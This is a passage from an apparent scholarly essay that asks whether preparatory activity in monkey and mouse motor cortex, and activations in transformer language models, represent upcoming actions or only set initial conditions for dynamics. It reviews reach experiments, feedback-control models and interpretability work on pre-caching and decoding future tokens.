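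The idea of directive content suggests a replacement for the third criterion. It should be possible for the state to specify one word while the model writes another, and for this to be a failure by some standard other than the mismatch itself. Harding's framework includes such a standard, because every task comes with a measure of how good an output is. If the state specifies "night" but the second line ends in "pain", the line is worse because it doesn't rhyme with "fright". Noise can change the numbers the oscillator produces, but it doesn't make them worse.

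Later accounts drop the requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for deciding when a model's internal states count as beliefs. Yetman omits it from four conditions that are meant to be jointly sufficient for representation. The state must carry information about a feature, the system must be able to exploit that information, doing so must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Robust behaviour need not be successful. For example, a traveller who always holds a map the wrong way round reliably gets lost, but is still using a map.

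Yetman limits the account to descriptive representations, so it doesn't directly cover instructions. Robustness is still a useful test for signals about future actions, because it shows whether the behaviour survives small disturbances. It is close to Ward's requirement that the same outcome be reachable in different ways.

### Can a state be both?

Van Gelder thought that dynamics and representation were compatible. In a 1995 essay that Bechtel quotes, he and Robert Port wrote that dynamical systems "can be representational", although their rules apply to numbers. On this view, a state can be both the initial condition for an action and a representation of it.

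A small example shows how. Let an output x move halfway towards a stored value g at every step:

x(t+1) = x(t) + ½(g − x(t))

g(t+1) = g(t)

The system is linear, and its output after t steps is g + (½)^t (x(0) − g). A linear probe on x(0) and g can therefore decode every future output, just as in the oscillator. With g = 8, the output goes through 4, 6, 7 if it starts at 0, and through 12, 10, 9 if it starts at 16. If a disturbance moves the output from 7 to 11, the next values are 9.5 and 8.75, as the output moves back toward 8. The oscillator never corrects a disturbance. If something adds 1 to unit 1 at any step, then 180 steps later unit 1 will be 1 lower than it would otherwise have been, and the effect keeps returning.

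The value g is part of the initial condition and also meets Ward's requirements. A small change to g slightly changes where the output ends up, and the output rises or falls as needed to get there. The starting value x(0) is also part of the initial condition and affects later outputs, but it doesn't specify where they end up. So one part of a starting state can arguably represent the outcome while another part only contributes to it.

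The word "arguably" is needed because a heavily damped spring can follow the same rule for x. Suppose a screw sets the spring's resting length, and the spring returns to that length whether someone stretches or squeezes it. It would be strange to say that the screw's position represents the length. We could exclude the spring by requiring a separate component that uses g, as Bechtel might, or a history of learning that gave g its function, as Millikan and Shea might. But the equations for the two systems are the same, so we can't use them to determine which one contains a representation.

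Compatibilism is therefore right about what is possible, but it gives us no reason to think that the signal at the line break is more like g than like x(0).

### What the word adds

Suppose researchers knew a language model's dynamics completely, and could therefore calculate the rhyme from the state at the line break, as well as the effect of any change to that state. What more would they learn from being told that the state represents "night"?

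On van Gelder's view, talk of representation explains nothing that the system's dynamics don't already explain. If that is right, there is no reason to believe that the system contains representations. Even Yetman, who argues that language models do have representations, accepts that information plays no causal role. When activation patching changes the rhyme, the new activations alone cause the change, and the dynamics already account for them.

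The best reply is that a complete prediction can still be a poor explanation. Yetman borrows Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. A description of its nerve cells would differ each time and would miss what the cases have in common, which is that the squirrel represents a goal and the space around it. Similarly, a calculation that traces "night" through billions of weights applies to only one prompt, while the claim that the state specifies "night" covers many. It also lets us predict cases that nobody has calculated, such as that the model will still end the line on "night" if someone changes the third word.

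Treating a state as a representation also lets us describe a run as a failure. The dynamics are equally lawful whether a run leads to "pain" or "night", so to say that the "pain" run went wrong, we need some standard for what the state was supposed to produce.

This reply works only if the model is flexible enough that calling its state a representation helps explain its behaviour. The counting model isn't, because "add 2" already covers everything it does. A defender of dynamics can explain flexibility too, using an attractor, which is a set of states that a system returns to after a disturbance. If many different second lines lead to the same attractor, and it produces "night", then the attractor unifies the cases as well as a plan would. But van Gelder and Port themselves listed attractors among the things that can count as representations. If the two sides describe the same attractor,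 they will expect the same outputs from every experiment. They can then disagree only about whether the model's training and organisation give that attractor the function of producing "night".

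## What does preparatory activity in motor cortex do?

In motor cortex, the representational and initial-condition interpretations at first made different predictions about neural activity, so neuroscientists could test them against recordings. Most of these recordings come from monkeys waiting to reach for a target.

### The delayed-reach task

In a delayed-reach task, a monkey touches a spot in the middle of a screen and a target appears elsewhere on it. The monkey must wait for a go cue, typically up to a second later, before reaching. Electrodes record the firing rates of neurons (in spikes per second) in two neighbouring areas, primary motor cortex and dorsal premotor cortex, both of which project to the spinal cord. Soon after the target appears, many of these neurons begin to fire at different rates for different targets, and they continue to do so through the delay, while the arm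 stays still. This preparatory activity makes it possible to decode a reach in advance.

An early explanation, from work by Jun Tanji and Edward Evarts in 1976, is that preparatory activity is a weak version of movement activity. A neuron that fires strongly during rightward reaches would fire a little while the monkey prepares one. If a movement starts when activity crosses a threshold, this head start would make the reach start sooner. Eye movements seem to work much like this, and most models of reaching once assumed that reaches did too. Preparatory activity would then represent whatever movement activity represents.

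This explanation predicts that a neuron's tuning, the pattern of its firing rates across different movements, will be similar during preparation and movement. If preparatory activity is an initial condition, there is little reason to expect this similarity, because the dynamics can move neural activity far from its starting state.

Churchland and colleagues tested the prediction in 2010 with three monkeys. Monkeys A and B reached in seven directions, over two distances and at two speeds, for a total of 28 kinds of reach. Monkey J steered around virtual barriers, so some of its reaches were curved. The researchers recorded 310 neurons with single electrodes and collected a fourth data set from monkey J with implanted electrode arrays. For each neuron and each kind of reach, they averaged the firing rate around the go cue and again around the movement. They then correlated the two lists of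 averages.

| Data set | Kinds of reach | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey A | 28 | 0.21 |
| Monkey B | 28 | 0.19 |
| Monkey J | 27 per neuron | 0.06 |
| Monkey J, arrays | 108 | 0.13 |

The averages are positive but very small, and the average of 0.06 doesn't differ reliably from zero. Individual neurons varied widely. One had a correlation of 0.72, as the older view predicts, while another had a correlation of −0.71. Most neurons fell between the two clusters, one near 1 and one near −1, that would appear if neurons with matching tuning primed a movement and neurons with opposite tuning held it back, as some researchers had suggested.

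The correlation began to fall about 200 ms before the movement and was close to zero by the time the hand moved. Earlier studies had found agreement between the two periods partly because many of them averaged over whole populations of neurons, which cancels the differences between neurons and leaves the weak positive trend.

### Which variables best explain preparatory activity?

The low correlations count against the idea of a weak copy, but they don't rule out other possibilities. Preparatory activity might represent the endpoint of the reach, for example, while movement activity represents the hand's velocity. Preparatory activity might also have no systematic relation to the movement.

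Decoding alone can't settle this, because the endpoint, velocity and muscle activity of a reach all correlate with one another. If a probe can read one of them from preparatory activity, it can probably read the others too. Churchland and colleagues therefore worked in the opposite direction from a probe and asked which variables best predicted each neuron's preparatory firing rates. They fitted

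r ≈ b + Sβ

where r lists the neuron's preparatory rates, one for each kind of reach, and b is a baseline rate. S is a table with one row for each kind of reach and one column for each candidate variable, and β holds the weights. To test the endpoint, for instance, S has two columns, for the horizontal and vertical position where the hand stops. The weights then point in the direction in which the neuron's firing rate rises fastest, known as its preferred direction.

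The researchers called each set of candidate variables a space and tried three types:

- **Task variables** that they picked by hand, such as the target's position, the hand's peak speed or its initial velocity.
- **Full time courses** of the hand's motion or of muscle activity, each compressed to a few numbers per reach.
- **Movement-period neural activity**, compressed in the same way.

The compression used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation between reaches. Each reach then has a score for how strongly it contains each pattern.

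To score a space, they left out one kind of reach, fitted the weights to the others and predicted the neuron's firing rate for the missing one. A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the neuron's average rate scores 0. The space built from movement-period neural activity scored highest in all four data sets. When the spaces were limited to three variables, two that combined position and speed also did very well for monkeys A and B, but only one of these could be applied to the mazes, and it did poorly there.

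This is surprising because the same neurons' preparatory and movement tuning barely correlated. The winning space might have contained leftover preparatory activity, since its time window opened 150 ms before the movement. The researchers had built the space for each neuron from the activity of all the other neurons, but those neurons could also have had leftover activity. So they inverted the movement-period activity for a random half of the neuron–reach pairs, leaving the earliest part intact. The scores fell sharply, which means that leftover activity alone could not explain the original scores. When they instead started the window at movement onset, the scores stayed at 94% to 97% of their original level.

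A "kitchen sink" space with 9 or 11 task variables did worse than the neural space, so the number of variables doesn't explain the result either. Preferred directions were also more stable in the neural space when the researchers estimated them twice from different random samples of reaches.

A linear dynamical system would produce this combination of results. As in the oscillator simulation, its later activity is a sum of fixed patterns across the population, and the starting state sets how strong each pattern is. A single unit's starting activity may look unrelated to its own later activity, but it is still a linear function of those strengths.

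Churchland and colleagues concede that preparatory activity might instead represent complex biomechanical features of the reach that nobody has measured or guessed, and that movement activity might represent the same features in a different way. The neural space would then explain preparatory activity better than the other spaces because it alone contained the right variables. They also found individual neurons that other spaces explained better, and they think some neurons may truly represent variables such as the target's location.

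This concession is important because the test works by elimination. The test gives good evidence that the population as a whole doesn't simply represent the endpoint, speed or other variables on the list, but weaker evidence against representation in general. By Ward's standard for directive representation, a preparatory state could specify a reach without matching any listed variable, provided it could bring about that reach through different behaviours. The experiment didn't test this, since nothing pushed the arm off course or forced the monkey to reach the target in a new way.

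### Preparing without moving

If these neurons project to the spinal cord, their preparatory activity ought to move the arm. One way it could avoid this is if changes in different neurons cancel. Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates, measured relative to rest. If one rises by 10 and the other falls by 10, the muscle's input doesn't change. If the dynamics then rotate the state by a quarter turn, from (10, −10) to (10, 10), the input rises to 20 above rest. The same rotation would take a starting state of (−10, 10) to (−10, −10), putting the input 20 below rest.

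Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014) found evidence of this kind of cancellation in monkeys in *Cortical activity in the null space*. Researchers call patterns that cancel "output-null" and patterns that reach the muscles "output-potent". More generally, Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) report in their review, *Embodied sensorimotor control*, that preparatory and movement activity vary along nearly perpendicular directions in the space of firing rates.

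Output-null activity can affect the arm later. In the model by Kao and colleagues, for example, the starting states send no command to the arm at first but are "prospectively potent", meaning that they influence its later movement. An experimenter who checked only for an immediate effect would mistake this activity for an unused signal.

Some researchers question the cancellation explanation. Lebedev (2017), in a commentary also titled *Cortical activity in the null space*, argues that the explanation appears to contradict some earlier results. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, studied an area that helps monkeys' eyes follow moving objects. Preparatory changes in firing rate in this area predicted the eye movement, which they take as evidence against the output-null account. They propose that the area's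 output sets how strongly visual motion drives the eyes. Increasing this gain would cause no movement until there was motion to follow. The eye and arm systems are different, so both explanations could be right.

### Does preparation occur without a delay?

The delay is an artificial part of the task, so preparatory activity may be an artifact of it. The activity might suppress the reach until the go cue, or it might be helpful but unnecessary, so that the brain skips it when there is no time.

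*Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* (Lara, Elsayed and colleagues, 2018) compared three situations in two monkeys. In the first, the monkeys waited for a go cue as usual. In the second, they could reach whenever they liked, but the reward grew as they waited, for up to 1.2 seconds. In the third, the target shot towards the edge of the screen as soon as it appeared, and the monkeys had to catch it. They began these reaches after about 200 ms on average, faster than when they had a delay in which to prepare.

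The researchers used ordinary delayed reaches to find the directions in which activity varied during preparation and, separately, during movement. They then looked for activity along the same directions in the other two situations. Preparatory activity grew as the monkeys came closer to reaching by choice, whereas it should have faded if it suppressed movement. It also appeared before the rushed reaches, although only a few tens of milliseconds before movement activity. For each direction of reach, the preparatory state was similar in all three situations.

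So preparatory activity isn't just a product of waiting, and its speed makes slow, deliberate planning an unlikely explanation. But these results don't show that the reach depends on this activity. Better evidence of that dependence comes from a 2007 experiment in which Churchland and Shenoy disrupted the activity. Monkeys normally react faster after a delay because they have had time to prepare, and Lara and colleagues report that the disruption erased this advantage.

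The disruption result makes it hard to regard preparatory activity as an unused signal, but it doesn't help decide whether the activity is an instruction or an initial condition. In either case, the brain would need time to restore the activity before the reach could begin.

### When is it worth preparing?

An initial condition has to come from somewhere, and Lara and colleagues' rushed reaches show that the brain can set one quickly. Kao and colleagues studied how, using their model of motor cortex and a two-jointed arm. The simplest method is to apply a constant input that holds the network at the desired starting state. Unfortunately, the network then settles about as slowly as a movement unfolds, which takes hundreds of milliseconds. A faster method corrects the state as it goes:

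u = u* + K δx

Here u is the input to the network, u* is the constant input for the chosen reach, and δx is the gap between the current state and a suitable starting state. The matrix K, which converts the gap into a correction, is the same for every reach. Kao and colleagues derived K by jointly minimizing the size of the input and the error that the movement would have if it began now. With this control, the model could reach accurately after 50 ms of preparation, even though most neurons' firing rates were still far from their eventual values. The control had already corrected the gap along the few directions that matter for the movement.

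That model assumed a preparatory phase. Schimel, Kao and Hennequin (2024), in *When and why does motor preparation arise in recurrent neural network models*, removed the assumption. They pointed out that the same network can produce the same reach with inputs that arrive only before the movement or only during it. They let inputs arrive at any time and searched for those that minimized a total penalty on the hand's distance from the target, movement before the go cue and the size of the inputs.

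The model's best solution involved preparation. With a delay of 300 ms or more, its inputs before the go cue were about 1.3 times as large as those after it, by the researchers' measure. Preparation made reaches faster and reduced the input needed during the movement. Longer delays brought little further benefit, and the preparatory inputs still arrived only in the last few hundred milliseconds of the delay, because the effect of any earlier input would have faded.

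Churchland explains in *Motor Networks*, a 2024 commentary on the study, that preparation is useful when a network has two properties. Inputs must be able to change the network's activity without changing its output, and the dynamics must be strong enough for those changes to shape later output.

These models give a reason for preparatory activity to exist even if it only sets a starting state, but they also rest on convenient assumptions. Schimel and colleagues' model is given the exact length of the delay in advance, whereas monkeys usually face an uncertain delay. More importantly for the question of representation, an algorithm computes the inputs using the target's location, and the researchers didn't model the brain circuits that would compute them. Something upstream of motor cortex may therefore have to represent the target even if motor cortex doesn't.

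### Are rotations a sign of dynamics?

In 2012, Churchland and other researchers reported that motor cortex activity rotates during reaches. They compressed the activity of many neurons to six numbers, x, and fitted the rule

dx/dt = Mx

They required M to be skew-symmetric, so flipping it across its diagonal reverses the sign of every entry. With two variables, such a matrix can only move the state around a circle. This rule fitted the recordings well, and they found little rotation in simulated neurons that represented the hand's velocity. Many researchers took the rotations as a sign that motor cortex generates a reach with its own internal dynamics, starting from the state that preparation has set.

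However, Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, showed that neurons tuned to velocity can produce rotations too. They simulated 200 neurons, each firing most for one direction of reach. In the 2012 simulations, all neurons had the same time lag relative to the movement. Michaels and colleagues varied the lags about as much as recordings suggest (a standard deviation of 72 ms), and strong rotations appeared. The rotational rule explained 79% as much variance as an unrestricted linear rule in their simulation, and 77% as much in recordings from a monkey.

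To tell the two cases apart, they shuffled each neuron's activity across reaches, separately from the other neurons. They then kept swapping reaches until the relationships between neurons closely matched the original ones again. The simulated velocity neurons rotated about as much after shuffling as before (p = 0.71), because shuffling doesn't affect time lags. In the monkey data, the shuffled versions rotated significantly less than the original (p < 0.001). The same was true of a simulation in which each reach had its own starting point on a set of shared oscillations.

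Michaels and colleagues conclude that a dynamical system explains motor cortex better than tuning does. Their test counts against simple velocity tuning with lags but is less decisive against richer tuning. Neurons that also responded to position and acceleration came closer to passing (p = 0.09), and the researchers say the test can't separate all possible models. Rotations may also have other sources, since *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* attributes them to waves of activity passing across the cortex. They may not be general either. In *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp*, Suresh, Goodman and colleagues (2020) didn't find rotational dynamics in primary motor cortex when monkeys grasped objects.

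Another objection is that the rotations may come from outside the cortex. Kalidindi and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, trained networks to move a simulated arm while receiving delayed signals about its joints and muscles. They also trained networks with no connections between the units within a layer, so that only the incoming signals could produce changing activity. Both kinds of network learned to reach, and activity rotated in both, although the rotational rule fitted the activity better in networks with the internal connections (explaining 70% of the variance, compared with 46% without them). The joints were a likely source of the rotations, since a joint's velocity changes before its position does, and plotting one against the other traces a loop. In monkeys, the researchers also found rotations in somatosensory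 cortex, which receives signals from the limbs.

Feedback from the arm can't explain all the activity in motor cortex, as Kalidindi and colleagues acknowledge. Complex activity appears there 100 to 150 ms before the arm moves, when there is no movement to sense. Once the arm is moving, feedback could contribute a lot.

If it does, the initial-condition reading has to cover a broader system. The dynamics would run through the cortex, the spinal cord and the arm, and preparatory activity would be one part of the starting state. But a feedback controller also needs a target. Kalidindi and colleagues gave their reaching networks the target's location as an input, which plays much the same role as the stored value g in the earlier example of an output that moves halfway to its goal at each step. If the brain works this way, some signal has to specify the target while the hand is moving, though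 it need not be the preparatory activity in motor cortex.

### Inputs during the movement

Sauerbrei and colleagues raised a related challenge in 2020 with experiments on mice. According to Schimel and colleagues, the experiments showed that motor cortex needs input from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to produce the right pattern of activity during a movement. If so, a starting state alone would not be enough to determine the movement.

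This rules out the extreme version of the initial-condition reading, in which the cortex runs on its own after the go cue, but not a more moderate version in which the starting state and later input both shape the reach. Schimel and colleagues allowed input throughout the reach, and their model still prepared, because the starting state reduced how much input it needed later. It is still unknown how much of a real reach depends on the starting state and how much on later input.

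Churchland's commentary notes that activity along the preparatory directions shrinks during a successful movement and increases again only when the animal has to correct the movement or perform another action. This is expected if the activity sets a starting state and the dynamics then take over. A goal that the brain uses throughout the reach should persist until the hand arrives, so if the brain has such a goal, it probably holds it somewhere else or in a different form.

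Sequences of movements also suggest that preparatory activity sets initial conditions. When monkeys make two quick reaches in a row, each reach has its own preparatory phase, and Schimel and colleagues' model reproduces this pattern. If preparatory activity were a plan for the whole sequence, a single phase at the beginning might be enough. Separate phases make more sense if each stretch of dynamics needs its own initial condition, although another area could still hold a plan for both reaches.

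### Discrete states in mice

Some of the best evidence that preparatory activity can act like a stored choice comes from mice. In these experiments, a mouse receives a cue, waits, and then licks to the left or right. In a 2019 study, Inagaki and colleagues used light to disturb activity in the premotor area during the wait. According to Almani and colleagues' review, the activity returned to where it would have been without the disturbance on trials that ended in a correct lick, but had switched to the activity corresponding to the other lick on trials that ended in an error.

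This pattern suggests two attractors, one for each choice. The state recovers from a small disturbance, but a large enough one moves it to the other attractor, where it stays. The oscillator, by contrast, never corrects a disturbance. A state that is stable, is specific to one action and can be wrong for the current trial has several of the features philosophers look for in a representation.

Someone who favours the initial-condition reading can reply that a starting state also needs protection from noise. In Kao and colleagues' model, feedback control would push a disturbed state back towards a suitable starting point without any internal symbol for the reach. The switches are harder to explain with this model, because its feedback always corrects towards the starting point for the reach it was given. An attractor model explains them easily, but its two attractors could simply be two stable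 starting states.

The mouse results therefore show how the brain holds a choice during a delay, but not whether holding a choice amounts to representing it. They also may not apply to monkeys' reaches, because a mouse in this task has only two options, while a reach can end anywhere on the screen.

### Brain-computer interfaces

Engineers can decode intended reaches from motor cortex whether its preparatory activity represents the movement or sets the initial conditions for it. Michaels and colleagues demonstrated this with a recurrent network that they trained to produce reaches in 13 directions. They didn't build in any tuning, and each unit's preferred direction, the one for which it fired most, shifted during the movement. A classic decoding method called the population vector, which adds up the units' preferred directions weighted by their activity, still predicted the direction of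 each reach very well. A standard model of velocity tuning also explained an average of 63% of the variance in the units' activity, similar to what it explains in real neurons. Success with such methods in patients is therefore little evidence that motor cortex represents direction or velocity.

*NI-ACT* used a decoded reach to control a simulated robot arm. The system read a short stretch of a monkey's recorded activity once, and a separate program then used cameras to guide the arm to an object and pick it up. Nothing in the scene indicated which object to choose. When the researchers substituted activity from a reach in another direction, the arm went to a different object. Activity from before the go cue was enough to produce complete grasps.

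The system also completed the grasp more often with signals from premotor cortex than from primary motor cortex (77% versus 53%) in maze trials where the hand had to set off in a different direction from the target. On straight reaches, the two areas revealed the goal about equally well (83% and 81%). This fits the idea that premotor cortex represents the goal separately from the first part of the movement. But a starting state that takes the hand around a barrier also determines where the hand ends up, so a decoder trained on target directions could learn to extract the endpoint from it.

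Substituting one neural signal for another resembles activation patching, except that the signal goes to a robot rather than the monkey's own spinal cord. The experiment shows that a downstream system can use preparatory activity as an instruction about which object to grasp. The researchers note that it doesn't show how the monkey's brain uses this activity. Finding out would require making the substitution inside the brain and observing where the monkey's hand goes, ideally with an obstacle in the way.

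## Why does a language model's state carry information about later text?

In motor cortex, activity along the preparatory directions shrinks once a reach begins, so preparation can affect the rest of the reach only through the activity that follows. A language model keeps the results of its earlier computation and can use them at every later token, so a signal can affect later text without persisting from one token to the next.

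### State and dynamics in a transformer

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, use the example "Madison Square Garden is located in", which the open model GPT-J-6B continues with "New York City". At every layer, the model computes three vectors for each token, called a query, a key and a value. Attention at token i compares that token's query q with the keys k of all tokens up to and including i, and takes a weighted average of their values v:

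Attn_i = Σ a_ij v_j, where a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j) / Σ exp(q_i·k_m)

Both sums run over the tokens up to i, and the formula omits a scaling constant. At "in", the result helps the model predict "New", which becomes the next input token.

The model doesn't process the earlier tokens again, because it has stored their keys and values from every layer in the KV cache. The size of this cache grows with the number of tokens times the number of layers (*TokenGate*, 2026). At "New", attention reads the cached entries for "Madison", "Garden" and the other earlier tokens, and the model predicts "York".

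*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) distinguishes two channels through which information moves between tokens. Attention carries information upwards, from one layer at an earlier token to the next layer at a later token. Information returns to the bottom layer only through the token that the software picks. For example, the last layer's output at "in" reaches later tokens only as the word "New".

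The state of a transformer is therefore the whole cache together with the newest token. At each step, the model runs that token through all the layers, adds its keys and values to the cache and picks the next token. After a 1,000-token prompt, a model with 32 layers has 32,000 entries in its cache, and a probe typically reads the activations behind one of them. No single activation is the initial condition for the response. The prompt specifies the initial condition completely, because the model would compute the same cache from the same text.

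### Layers as time steps

The comparison with motor cortex works best within a single token, where one vector passes through a series of updates. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) treated the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B as 64 time steps, two per layer. It recorded the 4,096 activations at the last token of each of 1,000 passages and plotted each activation against its rate of change across the layers. The activations traced 10.74 loops on average. Shuffling the order of the layers reduced this to about zero.

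These loops resemble the rotations in motor cortex but are weaker evidence of interesting dynamics. Any quantity that repeatedly rises and falls traces loops when plotted against its own rate of change, as a joint's position and velocity do. The rotations in motor cortex, by contrast, involve relationships between different neurons.

Fernando and Guitchounts also moved the vector to new positions at different layers and tracked where it went. It came back closer to its usual path when moved in the middle layers than when moved in the first layer or near the end. They call this behaviour attractor-like, but they tested only one prompt and acknowledge that such large jumps may not show how the model responds to subtler changes.

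A second paper, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026), computes each layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change to the activations before the layer alters the activations after it. About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, which indicate rotation. A matrix of random numbers this size would have about 99%, so this figure alone isn't evidence of anything the model has learned.

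They got a more informative result by multiplying the Jacobians of all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The product had an effective rank of 6.7, meaning that small changes at the first layer reach the last layer along only about seven of 4,096 directions. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank was about 326 before training and 42 after it, so the narrowing is mostly learned. This resembles Kao and colleagues' model of motor cortex, in which only about eight directions of the starting state had much effect on the movement.

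However, these numbers measure only how a change affects the same token's final activations. A change that disappears before the final layer could still alter the keys and values used at later tokens. The comparison with motor cortex also fails in other ways. Each layer has its own weights, whereas the same cortical circuit operates throughout a reach. The updates stop after a fixed number of layers and restart at the first layer for the next token. Earlier vectors also remain available, unlike past activity in the cortex.

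Transformers have a counterpart to output-null activity, the activity in motor cortex that has no immediate effect on the muscles but shapes the later movement. A transformer can compute something that doesn't affect its prediction of the next token but that it uses at later tokens through attention. It is less obvious why a model trained to predict the next token would do this.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

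*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations for why a model's activations help it predict later tokens. In pre-caching, training makes the model compute something at one token because it will be useful later, even if it is irrelevant to the next prediction. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the information that most helps the next prediction also happens to help later ones. For example, a model predicting "New" after "Madison Square Garden is located in" benefits from identifying the city, and the same information then helps it predict "York".

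Pre-caching is possible because of how training assigns credit. The model's total error, or loss, is the sum of its losses ℓ_j at every position j in a text. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, but we can write θ_i for the weights as position i uses them. Training then adjusts the weights according to

Σ_i Σ_{j≥i} ∂ℓ_j/∂θ_i

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at the current position, while those with j > i change what the model computes at position i so that it predicts better at a later position.

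Wu and colleagues removed the terms with j > i, a method they call myopic training:

1. The model processes a training text and computes activations at every token.
2. When attention reads from earlier tokens, it reads a copy of their activations. The copy has the same values, but the training software treats it as a constant.
3. The loss at each token can therefore change the weights only through the computation at that token.
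4. The researchers train a second model of the same design in the ordinary way and compare the two losses. The difference is their estimate of the myopia gap.

The myopic model can still use any information in the earlier activations, including breadcrumbs, but training no longer rewards it for preparing information for later.

They first tried a task that is hard to do without preparation. At each position n, the model receives a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The correct output is

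y_n = z_n Σ sin(10 x_{n−i}) + (1 − z_n) x_n

where i runs from 1 to 10. When the switch is 0, the model only has to repeat x_n. When it is 1, the model has to add up the sines of ten earlier inputs, which is much easier if it has already computed each sine when the input arrived.

Two-layer transformers with ordinary training learned to do this. Their normalized loss was between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on p, while the myopic models scored between 0.97 and 1.26, which is the score of a model that always answers 0. In the ordinary models, a linear probe could read sin(10x_n) after the first layer. The probe can't have computed the sine, because x_n and sin(10x_n) have almost no linear relationship. The models learned to store sin(10x_n) even with p = 0.01, when there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will use it.

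On real text, preparation made much less difference. Wu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's architecture and 124 million parameters on 4.6 million short text sequences. The table gives the average loss per token, where lower is better.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Myopic training, with earlier activations taken from the ordinary model | 3.26 |
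| No information from earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Reading earlier activations lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieved 1.93 of that improvement, or 94%. Breadcrumbs could therefore account for nearly all the benefit. The third row shows how much accuracy the ordinary model loses at the current token by helping with later ones. A model optimized only for the next token, but using the ordinary model's earlier activations, has a loss just 0.02 lower.

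Loss averaged over all tokens can hide preparation that matters only occasionally. Words that end rhyming lines make up a tiny share of ordinary text, so a model could prepare every rhyme far in advance and hardly change its average loss.

The gap also grew with size when Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They started with models that had already been trained normally, so the myopic versions may have kept some prepared information, making the gap look smaller. They described pre-caching in the larger models as no longer negligible. Current models are far larger, so the GPT-2 result is a poor guide to them.

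Arithmetic also showed a larger effect than text. When multiplying a seven-digit number by a four-digit number, a GPT-2-sized model with ordinary training was right 96% of the time, compared with 60% for the myopic one. Another test padded numbers of up to five digits with extra zeros. The padding helped the ordinary model, which suggests that it used the extra positions for computation. But the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%.

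A later paper, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), adds a third explanation, circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation it learns because it is useful at some positions may also run at others where it isn't. For instance, a model that tracks rhymes near the end of a line might compute the same information in the middle of a line, or in prose. A probe could find that information even if the model didn't use it there.

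Evidence of pre-caching also doesn't show that a model represents its future output. The stored sine is one of ten terms in an answer that the model may never have to give, and it doesn't specify that answer. The same paper points out that myopic training stops models from deliberately learning even an induction head, a simple mechanism for continuing repeated patterns. If "Garden" followed "Square" earlier in a text, the mechanism predicts "Garden" the next time "Square" appears. For this to work, an earlier layer must have marked "Garden" as the word that came after "Square". That mark is preparation in Wu and colleagues' sense, but it records the order of words already in the text.

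Under a function-based theory of representation such as Millikan's or Shea's, pre-caching is evidence about a signal's function, because training kept the signal for its later use. But it doesn't show whether the signal represents a future word or a fact about the prompt that will help the model choose one.

### How far ahead can text be read?

In *Future Lens*, Pal and colleagues tried to recover tokens a few positions ahead from a single GPT-J-6B vector, such as "York" from the vector at "in". A method based on activation patching did this better than linear probes. The researchers trained an unrelated prompt of ten artificial tokens to bring out the information, inserted the vector into the model's run on that prompt, and let the model continue. For the token after next, this method's accuracy reached more than 48% in the middle layers, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that predicts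 each token from the one before it.

The method relies on more than a single vector. The new run also contains the tokens in between, so "New" is already in the input when the model predicts "York". The layers above the insertion point, and all the layers at the later tokens, also help decode the vector. The test included only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy for the token after next ranged from 26% when the model's confidence in its next token was low to 95% when it was highest, so much of the success probably came from predictable phrases.

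How quickly the information fades depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* trained models the size of the smallest GPT-3 and measured this without a probe for any particular word. It compressed all the activations from a prompt, except those of the last layer, into a short code, and made similar codes for the last-layer activations at each later token. It then computed the mutual information between the prompt's code and each later code. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens.

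The information didn't fade in this way when the models had to find a path between two points in a network, given a jumbled list of the connections. On short paths, the prompt's activations carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. The paper compares this to working backwards from the goal, as a person might. On longer paths, the amount of information also stayed fairly high.

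Each network contained two correct paths and a decoy that shared no intermediate points with them. On short paths, the activations of the model with standard training carried 7.6 times as much information about the correct path it didn't take as about the decoy. On long paths, the ratio was 1.45. This suggests that the model had worked out something about which connections lead to the goal before it wrote anything. But the activations carry information about actions the model could have taken as well as the one it took, and mutual information can't show which of this information the model uses. The paper compares these values only with one another and doesn't treat them as a direct measure of planning.

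*ParaScopes* tried to decode an upcoming paragraph from Llama-3.2-3B's activations at the blank line before it. One method inserted these activations, at all layers, into a run with an otherwise empty prompt and let the model write. A second used a linear map to turn them into a vector that a separate text decoder could convert into sentences. *ParaScopes* scored the results by their similarity to the paragraph the model had actually written.

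| Source of the new text | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Inserted activations | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map and text decoder | 0.55 |
| Full context, written again | 0.82 |

The linear map mostly recovered the subject. Its text was in at least a related field 76% of the time but shared moderately specific details with the real paragraph only 3% of the time, compared with 15% for inserted activations. These results show that the activations at a blank line are enough to steer a model that has no other context. In the original run, the model could also read the whole prompt, so it may not have depended on those activations.

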